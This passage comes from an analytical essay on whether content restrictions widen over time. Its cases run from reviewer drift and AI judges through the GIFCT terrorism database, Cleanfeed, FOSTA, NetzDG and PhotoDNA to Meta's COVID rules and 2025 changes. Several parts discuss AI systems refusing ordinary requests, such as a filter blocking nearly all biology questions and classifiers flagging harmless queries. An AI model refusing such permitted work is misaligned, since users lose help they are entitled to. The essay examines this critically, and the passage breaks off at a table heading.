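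Fearnley and Habli's argument that the meaning of "safety" has widened depends heavily on the baseline. They compare engineers' use of the word with what governments and AI researchers say about AI, so some of the difference may reflect profession rather than change over time. If the baseline were early writing on extinction from AI, existential risk would be the original meaning and bias the addition. They also support their claim with selected quotations. Yearly counts of how often people used the word for each harm would be better evidence.

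Even if they are right, a word's meaning can widen without leading to more refusals. A government can count job losses as a safety problem without anyone wanting a chatbot to refuse questions about them. The wider meaning seems most likely to matter for offensive language and emotional topics, where developers might train models to refuse more because their safety tests now cover those areas. It explains little about the biology filters, since biological weapons threaten human health, which even the oldest and narrowest definition covers.

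### Telling a correction from drift

A wider concept may be a better one. Deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people, hardly existed when engineers defined safety, and a definition that left them out would be out of date. In other cases, people had overlooked an old harm. An adult tormented by colleagues in 1975 suffered whether or not psychologists called it bullying. If an AI company's reviewers begin to refuse requests they used to allow, they may have learned that these requests were dangerous all along.

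To find out whether its reviewers' standard of harm has widened, the company would first have to separate changes in their judgment from changes in the requests. Suppose reviewers marked 10% of a sample of requests as harmful in 2025 and 18% of a new sample in 2026. The company could mix the two samples, hide the dates and old labels, and have its current reviewers judge everything again. If they mark 18% of the 2025 requests as harmful, the standard has widened, but if they still mark 10%, the newer sample contains more harmful requests.

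A steady refusal rate is weak evidence that the standard behind it hasn't changed, because opposite errors can cancel out. The company would need to compare individual labels as well as totals. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes an AI model that marked 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true share, while missing 31.6% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagging 23.9% of the others.

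Another approach is to keep the texts the same and change only the definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) does this with AI models as judges, comparing, among other things, the 2021 and 2024 versions of a definition of protest. A company could apply two versions of its policy to the same old requests and count how many are classified differently.

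Earlier cases don't shift an AI judge's standards, provided the company keeps using the same model and starts it afresh each time. But AI judges can apply their own idea of toxicity instead of the definition they are given, as *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) warns. They can also be too sensitive to wording. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), changing the definition of gender bias shifted the ratings of two leading models about two and a half times as much as it shifted people's.

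These tests show whether a standard has moved but not whether it should have. If reviewers have corrected a mistake, they should be able to name the harm, and there should be evidence of it apart from their own labels, such as injuries or attempted crimes. They should also stand by their new judgment when shown their old decisions and some plainly dangerous requests for comparison. If they have merely drifted, many will probably change their minds. Drift of the kind Levari and colleagues found should also reverse when dangerous requests become common again, while a corrected standard shouldn't depend on the mix of requests.

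### From the laboratory to the review queue

These experiments are a good reason for moderators to check their standards, but they don't show that those standards are widening. The students had no written definition of blue, a threat or an unethical study, while moderators have rules, examples and colleagues to ask. Moderators also work for months rather than a single session. Albrecht and Spektor note that it's unclear whether the shift is a lasting change in the category or a passing effect of recent cases.

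In the colour experiments, the shift appeared mainly in the middle of the range, and people still called a very purple dot purple. By analogy, a tired reviewer might begin to refuse doubtful questions about toxins but would be unlikely to refuse one about mitochondria. That would require the boundary to keep moving, and no experiment here followed it through repeated rounds. Fable 5's block on nearly all biology, which Anthropic says it chose deliberately, doesn't look like this kind of drift.

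People who label training data may be more at risk of this drift than moderators. Many of them probably judge one item after another without learning whether they were right, the same conditions under which standards widened. Their labels also have a lasting effect, since a classifier trained on them will apply the drifted standard to every user. Telling labellers to be consistent is unlikely to be enough. It would probably help more to shuffle the items so that the mix stays constant, include some clearly dangerous ones, and give prompt feedback on cases whose answers experts have agreed on. The experts would have to recheck those answers from time to time in case some are wrong.

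A restriction could also change the mix of requests that reviewers see. Suppose a filter sends them 1,000 requests a day, 500 of them dangerous. If the company widens the filter so that it sends 5,000, including the same 500 dangerous ones, the dangerous share falls from 50% to 10%, the same drop that Lyu and colleagues used. If nobody corrects the reviewers, they may start to mark milder requests as harmful. If engineers then retrain the filter on those labels, it would flag more harmless requests, and the dangerous share would fall again.

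That would be a slippery slope, because the first widening would help cause the next. The opposite could also happen. If a block drives away ordinary users, the share of dangerous requests rises, and reviewers may become more lenient about doubtful cases. A company could find out which is happening by tracking the share of dangerous requests in its review queue and having reviewers judge the same hidden set of old requests every few months.

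## Platform rules that expanded

Internet companies restricted speech long before chatbots became popular, and several of their restrictions later expanded. In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, Citron (2018) predicted that others would expand too, and compared this censorship creep to the growth of American "fusion centers", which began as partnerships to combat terrorism and came to deal with all crimes and hazards.

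In 2008 the US senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube remove hundreds of al-Qaeda training videos, but YouTube removed only eighty. European officials had more success because they could credibly threaten new laws. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission later found that the companies had reviewed only 40% of reports in time and removed 28% of the reported posts. Its justice commissioner, Vera Jourová, warned them to act quickly if they wanted to show that legislation was unnecessary. The day before the Commission published these results, the companies announced a shared database of terrorist images.

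Citron argues that restrictions made under such pressure tend to spread. Officials can stretch vague terms, so a ban on inciting hatred might come to cover criticism of the Catholic Church for hiding sexual abuse. Platforms also apply their terms of service worldwide, so a post that a company deletes to satisfy a European official disappears everywhere, whereas a French court order would probably affect only France. Outsiders can't easily object, because they seldom see what a government has asked a company to remove.

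Some of Citron's evidence shows pressure for wider rules, but not that the rules widened. Jourová criticised the companies for failing to remove "fake news" along with illegal hate speech, but this doesn't establish whether they later banned it. A term as vague as "inciting hatred" may also make a rule too broad from the start. Rules can also widen for other reasons. In 2011, campaigners began asking platforms to ban nude images posted without the subject's consent. The major platforms did so after prominent victims complained in 2014. Citron attributes the change to market pressure and doesn't suggest that an earlier ban led to it.

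### The shared database of terrorist images

The four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, or GIFCT, in 2017, and it now runs the database. A member company that finds a terrorist image computes a hash, a string of numbers that works as a fingerprint. The main program converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it and reduces it to 256 bits, so slightly altered copies get similar hashes. Other members can then search for the image without exchanging it.

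At first the companies shared hashes only of images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. As GIFCT (2021) explains, there was no agreed definition of terrorism, and the list gave them common ground. As a result, nearly all the material came from Islamic State, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and other listed groups.

The first extension came on 15 March 2019, when a gunman live-streamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT created a separate label for the attacker's footage, and in April it set up a procedure for future attacks, covering mass violence as well as terrorism. By the end of 2025, the labels included ones for attacks on a bank in Louisville and a high school in Iowa.

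GIFCT expanded the database's scope again in 2021. Until then, the database couldn't include the manifestos that far-right attackers publish, although later attackers had cited them as inspiration. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that GIFCT would add manifestos and would use lists from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to add material from groups such as the Proud Boys. GIFCT's written rule, the *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), sets conditions for including material from groups that aren't on the UN list. The group must be non-governmental and have a recognisable logo, slogan or similar mark, its core ideology must be hatred of a protected category of people, and the material itself must call for violence.

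The database's contents have changed less than the rule for what it can include. In July 2021 it held about 320,000 distinct images and videos. GIFCT (2026) reports about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025, the same number that GIFCT (2025) reported a year earlier. Only about 200 of them were texts, four years after the decision to admit manifestos. The share of material from particular attacks rose from 7% to 13%. About 40% of that material came from one killing in Udaipur, India, while the Louisville attack accounted for three of 2.4 million hashes.

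"Glorification of terrorist acts", a label for content that praises or condones an attack, is the sort of vague term Citron warned about. It makes up about three quarters of the labels that describe behaviour. But it already covered 77% of the database in July 2021, before the second extension, so creep didn't cause its large share. At that time the material also had to come from a listed group, which limited how broadly anyone could apply the label.

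Outsiders can't tell how much harmless material the database contains. By the end of 2025 members had commented on about 2% of the hashes, mostly to agree with them. Members choose which hashes to comment on, so their agreement is a poor guide to the other 98%. Citron also feared that small companies would treat every match as an automatic ban. GIFCT says that a match doesn't trigger removal and that each member decides for itself, but a company with few reviewers could still delete everything that matches.

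The original rule probably helped cause the wider one. The Christchurch attack was a new event, and the companies would have tried to remove the video even without a database, but the database let them share hashes of it with little extra work, as in Volokh's example of the street cameras. The 2021 extension looks more like a response to a demand for equal treatment, which could not have arisen without the original list. Consultants who assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights reported a widespread view that the list's narrow scope reflected bias, because it focused on Islamist extremists and neglected white supremacists.

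The database's expansion hasn't led to the outcome Citron feared most, governments using it against protesters or critics. The published rules don't allow that, and many people would consider the inclusion of neo-Nazi manifestos that call for murder an improvement. The slope mechanism seems to have been real, but a slippery slope argument against the original database would also need a later step bad enough to outweigh the database's benefits.

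More frequent use of a procedure can also be mistaken for a wider scope. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) counts 14 uses of its incident procedure that year, up from seven in 2024. But only two of the 14 led to new labels in the database, compared with four the year before, and GIFCT revised the procedure in 2025. Anthropic joined GIFCT that year but isn't on its published list of members that use the database.

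### From child abuse pages to film piracy

In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that blocks web pages showing child abuse. According to McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, there was an obvious risk that copyright holders would want to use it too. A BT director told other internet companies that if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, BT "would simply cancel the project". The director also thought copyright holders were unlikely to choose BT to sue.

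Six Hollywood studios later took BT to court to make it block Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films, and in July 2011 the High Court ruled for them. A film industry representative said that the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology. The judge noted that the order merely required "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". McIntyre concludes that BT had weakened its own defence, since it could no longer argue that its duties under such an order would be unclear.

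The final order, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), gave BT 14 days to start blocking Newzbin2 and specified that using Cleanfeed would be enough. It also covered any other address whose main purpose was to give access to the site, once the studios told BT about it. The judge had therefore anticipated evasion, and the list could grow without a new ruling.

But there was another cause besides Cleanfeed. *Ten essential points from Newzbin2* (2011) begins with a European directive that required member states to let copyright holders seek orders against internet providers. The studios had also won a case against the operators of an earlier version of the site, but Newzbin2 then appeared at the same address, run by unknown operators who were apparently abroad. The studios would have had good reason to sue internet providers even if nobody had blocked child abuse pages. SCL's *Online Copyright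 Infringement* (2011) describes the case as a test, which the studios intended to follow with similar applications against all the other large providers.

Cleanfeed probably made the order easier to obtain but wasn't essential to it. *Ten essential points from Newzbin2* predicted that other providers would argue mainly about whether they were technically able to block the site. A provider with no blocking system would have had a better defence than BT. Researchers could measure how much an existing system mattered by comparing European countries under the same directive that had blocked child abuse pages before the first copyright cases with those that had not.

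BT's promise to cancel Cleanfeed was never a strong safeguard. Once the system was working, BT could have kept the studios from using it only by shutting it down, which would have let customers reach child abuse pages again. McIntyre calls it unrealistic to think BT could simply switch it off. An AI company that promised to drop a bioweapons filter if anyone tried to use it for something else would face the same problem.

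The judge didn't expect a flood of applications, because studios would have to produce a lot of evidence each time, but *Ten essential points from Newzbin2* warned that exceptional remedies can become routine. The High Court returned to its Newzbin2 ruling when record companies asked it to order providers to block The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. In 2014 the owner of Cartier and Montblanc won orders to block sites that sold counterfeits. British trade mark law had no equivalent of the copyright provision behind the Newzbin2 order, but the court decided it had the power anyway and applied the conditions from the copyright cases.

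By then, precedent as well as cost made it easier to extend blocking to new uses. *Cartier v BT*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that BT had spent more than a million pounds on its original blocking system. In 2018 the Supreme Court observed that providers would have incurred most of these costs anyway, for example to block child abuse images or offer parental controls. It made trade mark owners pay the extra cost of each order but not the cost of the system. Each new use therefore still cost much less than the first.

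The later uses may still be justified. Newzbin2 had almost no lawful use, so blocking all of it deprived BT's customers of little that they had a right to. The judge added that this didn't automatically mean people could get sites blocked for defamation or invasion of privacy.

The courts added new categories to the same system, but the category of child abuse pages didn't widen. Citron describes something similar in the United States, where a database of child abuse images that uses Microsoft's PhotoDNA software "has not morphed" into a tool for censoring other material. Citron credits the clear definition of child pornography and the expert organisation in charge. But that database inspired the proposal for a terrorism database, which also supports PhotoDNA. So a clear definition can keep a list narrow even as the technology spreads to other uses. An AI company could likewise keep its definition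 of dangerous biology fixed while reusing the classifier's training methods for a dozen other subjects.

### FOSTA, Craigslist and Tumblr

American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law that made an exception by exposing websites to more lawsuits over sex trafficking. The law also made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The main pressure for it came from families of trafficking victims and from legislators angry at Backpage, a site with many advertisements for sex.

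The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018. Within two days, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section, including advertisements from people who only wanted a date. It said that people can misuse any service and that it couldn't put its other services at risk. President Trump didn't sign the bill until 11 April.

FOSTA almost certainly caused Craigslist to close its personals, and the closure was abrupt. Under the law, Craigslist could lose far more by missing an illegal advertisement. The personals were free to use, so closing them lost Craigslist little revenue, but its users lost a good deal more. A company in that position that weighs only its own losses will block the whole category, and an AI company might block all biology questions for the same reason. Craigslist's restriction was overbroad from the first day, even though the law that prompted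 it was narrower.

Tumblr's case is less clear. In December 2018 the blogging site announced that it would ban most images of nudity and sex, and its automated filter soon flagged many innocent pictures. A former engineer told the news site Vox that the ban had been an official project for about six months, mainly because Verizon, Tumblr's owner, couldn't sell advertising next to pornography. Apple had removed Tumblr from its app store in November, after child abuse images got past Tumblr's filters, but according to the engineer this only brought the deadline forward. Critics often blame FOSTA, which had become law eight months before the announcement.

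If the engineer is right, work on the ban began soon after FOSTA passed. That timing is consistent with a link between the two but doesn't establish one. Verizon's interest in advertising would probably have been enough to cause the ban by itself. FOSTA might have made the decision easier by adding legal risk to keeping adult material, but it didn't require a ban on nudity. Tumblr is much weaker evidence than Craigslist of a legal restriction spreading. In November 2022, Tumblr partly reversed the ban, allowing nudity again but not explicit sex acts.

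FOSTA's effects are hard to measure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once. It also found that sites selling sex had moved abroad, where American police have more trouble getting evidence. But the government had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, and that seizure could also have driven other sites abroad. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, most of the roughly one hundred online respondents said their finances had become less stable. They had chosen to take part, so their answers may not be typical.

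The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of how much a law restricts. Craigslist closed its personals section before anyone could have prosecuted it under FOSTA. A researcher who counted only court cases would conclude that the law had little effect.

### Germany's NetzDG and its imitators

Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, in June 2017. The law gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly illegal posts, and usually seven days for less obvious ones. It allowed fines of up to €50 million but made no new kind of speech illegal. Critics still predicted that networks would delete lawful posts on a huge scale, because the law punished them for leaving too much up but not for removing too much.

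The networks had to publish figures on complaints. Their reports for the first half of 2018 gave these totals:

| Network | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |

Together the networks removed about 18% of what people reported. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt, who studied the first reports for the Centre for European Policy Studies in 2018, concluded that the law hadn't pushed networks to delete posts before reviewing them, but were unsure whether it had done much to prevent hate speech.

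These figures refute the most extreme prediction, but a milder one could still be true. The removal rate doesn't show how many of the 87,304 removed items were lawful, so it can't show how much over-removal there was. Lawyers would have to judge a sample of the deleted posts to find out. The totals also leave out posts that a network deleted without waiting for a complaint.

Facebook's small number is probably misleading as well. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting, partly because the form for complaints under the law was hard to find. Many users complained through Facebook's ordinary system instead, and the report didn't count most of those complaints.

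Networks generally checked a reported post against their own rules first, and against German law only if it complied with those rules. If a post broke the network's rules, the network removed it worldwide. This supports Citron's point that a national demand can have global effects, but it doesn't show that the German law widened the networks' rules, because a network could also have removed a post that already broke them after an ordinary complaint.

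Germany expanded NetzDG in 2021 with a law that required networks, from February 2022, to report some kinds of illegal post to the federal police. The government presented the new duty as part of its response to far-right violence, after a neo-Nazi murdered the politician Walter Lübcke in June 2019 and another far-right attacker tried to enter a synagogue in Halle that October. NetzDG made the duty easier to write because it already listed the crimes and the companies, but the attacks might have led to a similar law without it. In 2021 parliament also gave users a way to contest deletions, so the changes didn't all favour removal.

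Other governments soon borrowed from NetzDG. Within weeks of its passage, members of Russia's ruling party proposed a bill that closely resembled it. In *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss counted 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar laws, including Venezuela and Vietnam. Some of these laws covered vague offences such as false news, and several of the countries lacked independent courts like Germany's.

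The spread of similar laws abroad fits Volokh's definition of a slippery slope better than anything that happened inside Germany, because German legislators took the first step and others took the worse one. Germany's example may have persuaded some people abroad that such a law was respectable, which is how the is-ought heuristic works. But Russia and Venezuela were censoring the internet before 2017 and hardly needed Germany's example. If a government copies the wording of a law it would have passed anyway, that isn't a slippery slope. The German example probably mattered more in countries where the legislature was undecided, but a count of similar laws doesn't reveal which countries those were.

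### What old versions of the rules show

Single cases may mislead because people remember the restrictions that grew. A better test is to follow many written rules over time. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) did this for the hate speech policies of eight platforms, counting the characteristics each policy protects, such as race, religion or disability. The average rose from fewer than five before 2010 to 13.

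That is good evidence of horizontal creep in the texts, but a longer list doesn't always make a wider rule. If a company replaces a ban on hatred of "any group" with a list of 13 protected characteristics, the count goes up but the rule covers fewer people. Researchers also have to choose the right document. The Future of Free Speech, the project behind the study, notes that Twitter's terms of service have never mentioned hate speech. Twitter put its restrictions in separate "Rules", which it first published in 2009, so anyone who compared only the terms of service would have found no change.

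The Platform Governance Archive, maintained by researchers at the University of Bremen, makes such comparisons easier by collecting past versions of the policies of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube back to their early years. The length of these documents can be a misleading measure of how much they restrict. In April 2018 Facebook published the detailed guidelines that its moderators had been using internally, which made its public rules much longer without changing the guidelines moderators applied. Exceptions and examples also add length, but they often narrow a rule.

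Even if platform rules did expand, that wouldn't show that early rules caused later ones. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies*, standards have largely converged around protecting specific groups or characteristics. If each company's rules had grown mainly out of its own earlier decisions, we would expect them to differ more, because the companies started with different rules. Twitter, for example, refused to ban hate speech until 2016, according to Citron, long after some of its competitors had banned it. The convergence suggests that the companies copied one another or responded to the same advertisers, campaigners and governments.

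Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the dates of policy changes with those of attacks, new laws and advertising boycotts. If several platforms with very different earlier rules all widened them in the month after an attack, the attack is the better explanation. If only the platforms that already had a related rule widened theirs, or if those platforms acted much sooner than the others, the earlier rules probably contributed.

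## Platform rules that stayed narrow or were withdrawn

Some platform rules have only been applied to the content they were written for, and companies have loosened or dropped others. If every restriction made the next one much easier to adopt, such cases should be rare.

### Matching known images of child abuse

Microsoft (2009) introduced PhotoDNA to stop people from sharing known images of child abuse. It works by matching hashes, like the terrorism database that later drew on it. Technology companies had spent years looking for software that could recognise any abusive image, including new ones. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA, told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that the team chose the easier problem of finding more copies of images that people had already identified. The first database held only pictures of children under 12 in explicit sexual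 acts, and human moderators had checked every picture three times.

A hash list limits how the restriction can spread because it flags a picture only if it nearly matches one that somebody has added. A classifier trained on abusive images may also flag a family's holiday photographs because they look similar. The list grew from 12 hashes in early tests to about 80,000, but this doesn't necessarily mean the definition of abuse widened, because people keep producing abusive images.

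Farid said people had predicted for over a decade that scanning for child abuse would lead to the suppression of political dissent, and that they had been wrong. The public can't inspect the lists because possessing the images is a crime, but users would probably have noticed if political pictures had begun to disappear.

Companies have also used matching in new places without changing what they look for. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, says Amazon scanned the training data for its AI models and filed about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. All of them concerned known images, but Amazon had filed them under "Generative AI", so they looked like evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse.

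The best-documented errors came after Google developed a classifier in 2018 to find images that nobody had identified before. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes two fathers who, in February 2021, each photographed his young son's genital infection for a doctor. Their phones backed up the pictures to Google, and the classifier flagged them. Google closed both accounts and reported the fathers. The police cleared both men, but Google refused to restore their accounts, and one father lost more than a decade of emails and photographs.

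We can infer little about the error rate from two cases, since Google disabled over 270,000 accounts for child abuse material in 2021 alone. Human reviewers were also supposed to confirm each flag, so the classifier wasn't solely to blame. But the two methods differ greatly in accuracy. Farid puts PhotoDNA's expected error rate at about one in 50 billion, or one false match every 50 days on a platform with a billion uploads a day. He compares it with a Facebook system that could tell broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy, which would make 90 million mistakes a day at the same volume. That system is old, and a company can require much more certainty before it acts, but no adjustment is likely to make a classifier as accurate as PhotoDNA.

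AI refusals resemble Google's classifier more than PhotoDNA. Users rarely send an exact copy of a known dangerous request, so a company can't avoid refusing harmless questions just by keeping a short, well-checked list of dangerous ones.

Microsoft's *PhotoDNA Cloud Service Terms of Use* (2018) allowed customers to use the service "solely" against child abuse and let Microsoft audit them. Microsoft has since extended PhotoDNA's licence to terrorist content and to intimate images of adults shared without consent, according to the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports that the company gave a version of PhotoDNA to StopNCII, a service for victims, in March 2024. By the end of August, Microsoft had acted on 268,899 images while piloting StopNCII's database in its search engine, Bing.

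Farid told Fairbrother that technology companies were slow to act against child abuse because, once they showed they could find it, people would ask them to deal with terrorism, drugs and weapons too. This is a slippery slope in which the first step makes later ones easier. It happened to some extent, but it did not lead to political censorship.

### When a restriction lets more people speak

Extending PhotoDNA to intimate images may even have helped free speech. Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, argue that people are wrong to see moderation only as a loss of expression. Online abuse drives its targets away, so a rule that silences an abuser may allow several other people to keep speaking.

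One of their examples is a woman they call Joan, whom somebody secretly filmed in a hotel bathroom. The blackmailer sent the video to her colleagues and classmates, whom he had apparently found through her social media accounts. She closed her Facebook account, which she used to keep up with friends, and took down her LinkedIn profile, which she needed for changing jobs. Citron interviewed more than 60 victims of intimate privacy violations, and nearly all had become less willing to express themselves.

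There is good evidence that people withdraw after abuse, but less evidence that rules bring them back. Penney asked 1,296 American adults how they would respond to a new law against online harassment. Citron and Penney report that 87% said it would have no effect on their speech or would make them more likely to speak. That is some evidence against a large chilling effect, but the combined figure doesn't show how many people would speak more. In later experiments with Alexis Shore, people who had suffered online abuse said they would be more willing to share intimate information once they learned of protective measures. These results measure only what people say they would do, and Citron and Penney both hold positions in a group that campaigns for such laws.

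Suppose a rule removes 100 abusive posts and, by mistake, 10 harmless ones. If the people targeted by the abuse then write 200 posts they would otherwise have withheld, the total number of posts rises. Nobody has measured well how many posts people write because of such rules, but leaving those posts out of the count treats their number as zero.

The argument works best for rules with a narrow definition and an identifiable victim. Citron and Penney note that the supreme courts of four American states upheld laws against sharing intimate images, partly because legislators had drafted them narrowly. The argument would support an AI company's refusal to make fake nude pictures of real people. It gives little support to blocking biology questions, because a student who asks about mitochondria isn't silencing anyone.

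### Facebook's nudity rule

Facebook's rule against nudity was overbroad for years, and the company narrowed it by adding exceptions. In 2015 it clarified that users could post photographs of breastfeeding and of scars from breast surgery. The best-known dispute came in September 2016, when the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted "The Terror of War", a 1972 photograph of a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook deleted the photograph and suspended him.

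The newspaper *Aftenposten* posted the picture too, and Facebook deleted it again. The paper's editor, Espen Egil Hansen, published a front-page open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, shared the photograph, and Facebook removed her post as well. On 9 September Facebook reversed its decision, citing the picture's historical importance. In October it announced that it would allow more posts that broke its rules but were newsworthy or important to the public.

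Facebook's decision was a correction, since hardly anyone thought that the photograph was sexual or that Facebook should suppress it, and no election or change of ownership explains the decision. But it took pressure from a national newspaper and a prime minister to get Facebook to make it. The father in San Francisco had a police report clearing him, and Google still wouldn't restore his account.

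An exception in the written rule doesn't always change what the software removes. In October 2020, Instagram's automated system deleted a Brazilian post with pictures of breast cancer symptoms, although the rule already allowed such pictures. Facebook restored the post only after the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions, took up the case. The rule was narrow enough but the system misapplied it, unlike in 2016, when the rule itself was at fault.

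### The COVID-19 rules

Before the pandemic, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed false health claims only in limited circumstances. In December 2019, for example, it began removing nine hoaxes about vaccines in Samoa during a deadly measles outbreak. On 28 January 2020 it adopted a wider rule with three conditions, set out in its request for advice from the Oversight Board (Meta, 2022). There had to be a public health emergency, and health authorities had to say that a claim was false and that it could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

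The list of banned claims soon grew. According to dated updates in Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), Meta added the claims that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines cause autism on 8 February 2021. By 2022 the list contained 80 claims, which Meta removed worldwide. Some of this growth followed events, as new COVID-19 vaccines led to new hoaxes about them. But the autism claim was decades old and concerned other vaccines, so a rule made for the pandemic had begun to cover a related subject.

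On 26 May 2021, Meta stopped removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, citing continuing investigations. It had banned them less than four months earlier. President Biden said the same day that he had asked the intelligence agencies to look harder into the virus's origin. Meta was right to lift the ban, because health authorities had not been able to rule the claim out. But the timing suggests that Meta depended on officials to tell it when to reconsider.

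The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* reports that Meta removed 27 million posts and other items under the rule between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. That is just under 5%, but it isn't the error rate, because some users never appealed and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. The Board also found that Meta had not asked the health authorities to re-evaluate the claims.

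In April 2023 the Oversight Board told Meta to keep the rule while the World Health Organization's emergency lasted, but to start reviewing all 80 claims. The emergency ended on 5 May. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* explains that the conditions for mass removal no longer held, so the company wouldn't review each claim. Meta ended the rule in the United States and kept it only in countries that still considered COVID-19 an emergency.

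Meta's rule is one of the better examples of a restriction that ended as designed. Meta wrote a condition into the rule in January 2020 and dropped the rule more than three years later, when the condition lapsed. But such a condition ends the good parts of a rule along with the bad. Because Meta skipped the review, nobody learned which of the 80 claims should never have been on the list, and the company could make the same mistakes in the next pandemic.

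Twitter withdrew its COVID-19 misinformation rule much more abruptly. It had introduced the rule in March 2020 and later extended it to vaccines. By September 2022 it had suspended 11,230 accounts and removed 97,674 items, according to Fox Business' *Twitter ends COVID-19 misinformation policy after Musk promises 'general amnesty'*. Twitter stopped enforcing the rule on 23 November 2022, about a month after Elon Musk bought the company. Poynter (2022) notes that Twitter changed the policy page without announcing it, and that users began commenting only five days later. Twitter published no review of its past decisions, so the change of owner explains the withdrawal better than any discovery of errors.

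In 2023, YouTube dropped its rule against false claims about past American presidential elections, and in 2024 it dropped its separate COVID-19 rule, both before Donald Trump returned to office. Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation* reports that a broader policy on medical misinformation now covers COVID-19. The COVID-19 rule therefore counts as withdrawn, although part of it survives in the broader policy.

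Politics seems to have mattered more in September 2025, when YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told House Republicans, who had been investigating it for about three years, that it would let banned creators return. Within days YouTube also agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. Alphabet wrote that the Biden administration had "pressed" it over certain content. In a letter, the senior Democrat on the investigating committee objected that none of the 20 employees it interviewed had described coercion (Raskin, 2025).

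Raskin is a partisan who chose which answers to quote, and several of those employees said only that they couldn't recall any threats. Alphabet's statement and the testimony could both be true, because officials can press a company without threatening it. If both are, YouTube was responding to political pressure in 2025 and may have been in 2021 as well.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. It also dropped several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. The new hate speech rule allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. Meta limited its automatic searches to serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and would usually wait for a user's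 report before acting on lesser ones.

Meta gave a reason unrelated to the election. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also delete fewer innocent people's posts. This is an ordinary tradeoff between false positives and false negatives, and with so many false positives, Meta had good reason to reconsider its filters.

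But Zuckerberg also called the recent elections a cultural tipping point. Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats against Zuckerberg. Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts, one of several settlements that Raskin lists. A high error rate explains why Meta would want more certainty before deleting a post, but not why it would permit particular insults against gay people, which a perfectly accurate filter could have kept removing. The filter changes were at least partly a correction, but the new permissions look more like a response to political power.

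Meta's report on the first quarter of 2025 gave the first figures after the change:

- The company removed or otherwise acted on about 1.6 billion items on Facebook and Instagram, down from about 2.4 billion in the previous quarter.
- Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half.
- Bullying and harassment rose on Facebook from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.
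- Meta acted on about 3.4 million items of hate speech, the fewest since 2018.

If a company deletes a third fewer posts, its mistakes should fall by about a third even if it becomes no more accurate. A fall of a half therefore suggests that accuracy improved somewhat, though the comparison is rough because the figure for deletions is global and the figure for mistakes is American. Meta also didn't explain how it had counted mistakes. If, for example, 15 of every 100 removals were mistakes before the change, there would be about 67 removals and 7.5 mistakes after it. The company would have avoided 7.5 wrong removals and given up about 25 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful those 25 posts were.

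The hate speech figure is the least informative because Meta had changed the definition. Posts that the new rule allows no longer count as hate speech, so the figure would have fallen even if users had posted the same things. The people these posts attack are more likely to notice a difference. In a 2025 survey of about 7,000 users by the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, 77% said they felt less safe expressing themselves on Meta's platforms. This is consistent with Citron and Penney's argument, but the respondents chose to take part, and many probably already opposed the changes.

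The Twitter and Meta cases are evidence that restrictions can shrink as well as grow, but much weaker evidence that companies end up with good rules. A rule that loosens when one party wins may tighten again when the other does, and neither change shows how many harmless posts the rule was blocking. Reversals still matter to the slope argument, because a bad restriction does less harm if it lasts two years instead of twenty.

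### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside three of the expansions.

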